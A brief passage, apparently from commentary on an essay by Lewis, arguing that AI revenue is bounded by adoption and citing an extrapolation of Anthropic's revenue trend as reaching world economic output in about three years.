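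Revenue also follows adoption, which can't grow forever even if the technology keeps improving. Another reader of Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its recent trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.
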